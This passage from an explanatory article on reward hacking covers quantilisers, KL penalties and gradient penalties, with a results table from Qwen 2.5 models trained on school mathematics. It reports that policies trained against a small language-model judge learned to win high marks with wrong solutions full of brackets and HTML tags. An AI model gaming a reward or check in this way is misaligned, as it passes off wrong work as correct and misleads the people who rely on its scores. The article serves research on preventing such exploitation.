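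Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 0.1 each time, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A harm that needs all ten steps could go from practically impossible to likely. Applying the quantiliser once to complete plans would avoid this, but the agent could no longer adapt to what happens along the way.

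Quantilisers have an advantage over agents that accept any result above some standard. Such an agent might build a maximiser to do its work, since that would meet the standard. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution.

### Real gains that restraint gives up

None of these methods distinguishes real improvements from false ones, so they all prevent some of both. In the pandemic simulator, the best of the six penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested achieved only about a fifth of the improvement available from training on the true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL regularisation as a last resort, because it limits the damage a proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy.

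Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the effect of a KL penalty with a reliable reward and with an exploitable one. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer and its format. The other came from a small language-model judge that had the correct answer but still gave high marks to wrong solutions full of brackets and HTML tags. These are the shares of test problems solved:

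| Method | 0.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, program | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty protected the larger model from the judge's errors, but it made the smaller one eight percentage points worse when the reward was reliable. This helps explain why some developers have stopped using it for tasks with checkable answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar loss even with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. A stronger KL penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Among the answers the checker accepted, the penalty kept the mix of right and wrong ones close to the starting model's, when training would have improved it.

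The gradient penalty in the table is meant to restrain the policy without tying it to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score a lot. They therefore penalise the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. Another of their methods keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets its reference point to the current policy. In a summarisation task, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%.

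Their theory assumes that true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, and they warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A reward model that is too simple is likely to contain such regions. For example, the straight line over the hundred actions has the same slope everywhere, so its slope doesn't distinguish action 100 from action 97.
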